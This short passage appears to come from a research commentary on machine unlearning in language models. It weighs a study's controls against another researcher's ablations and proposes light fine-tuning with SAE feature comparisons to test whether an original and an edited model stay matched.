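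The study gives much better evidence than Borobia's ablations that a measured difference in features affects behaviour, because its controls separate the effect of the chosen features from the effect of editing the representation at all. Its measure is harder to use, since it needs a set of retrained models and the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining. Light retraining, however, takes little compute. Fine-tuning the original and modified language models on the same few examples, and then comparing their outputs and SAE features, would show whether a match between the two models lasts.
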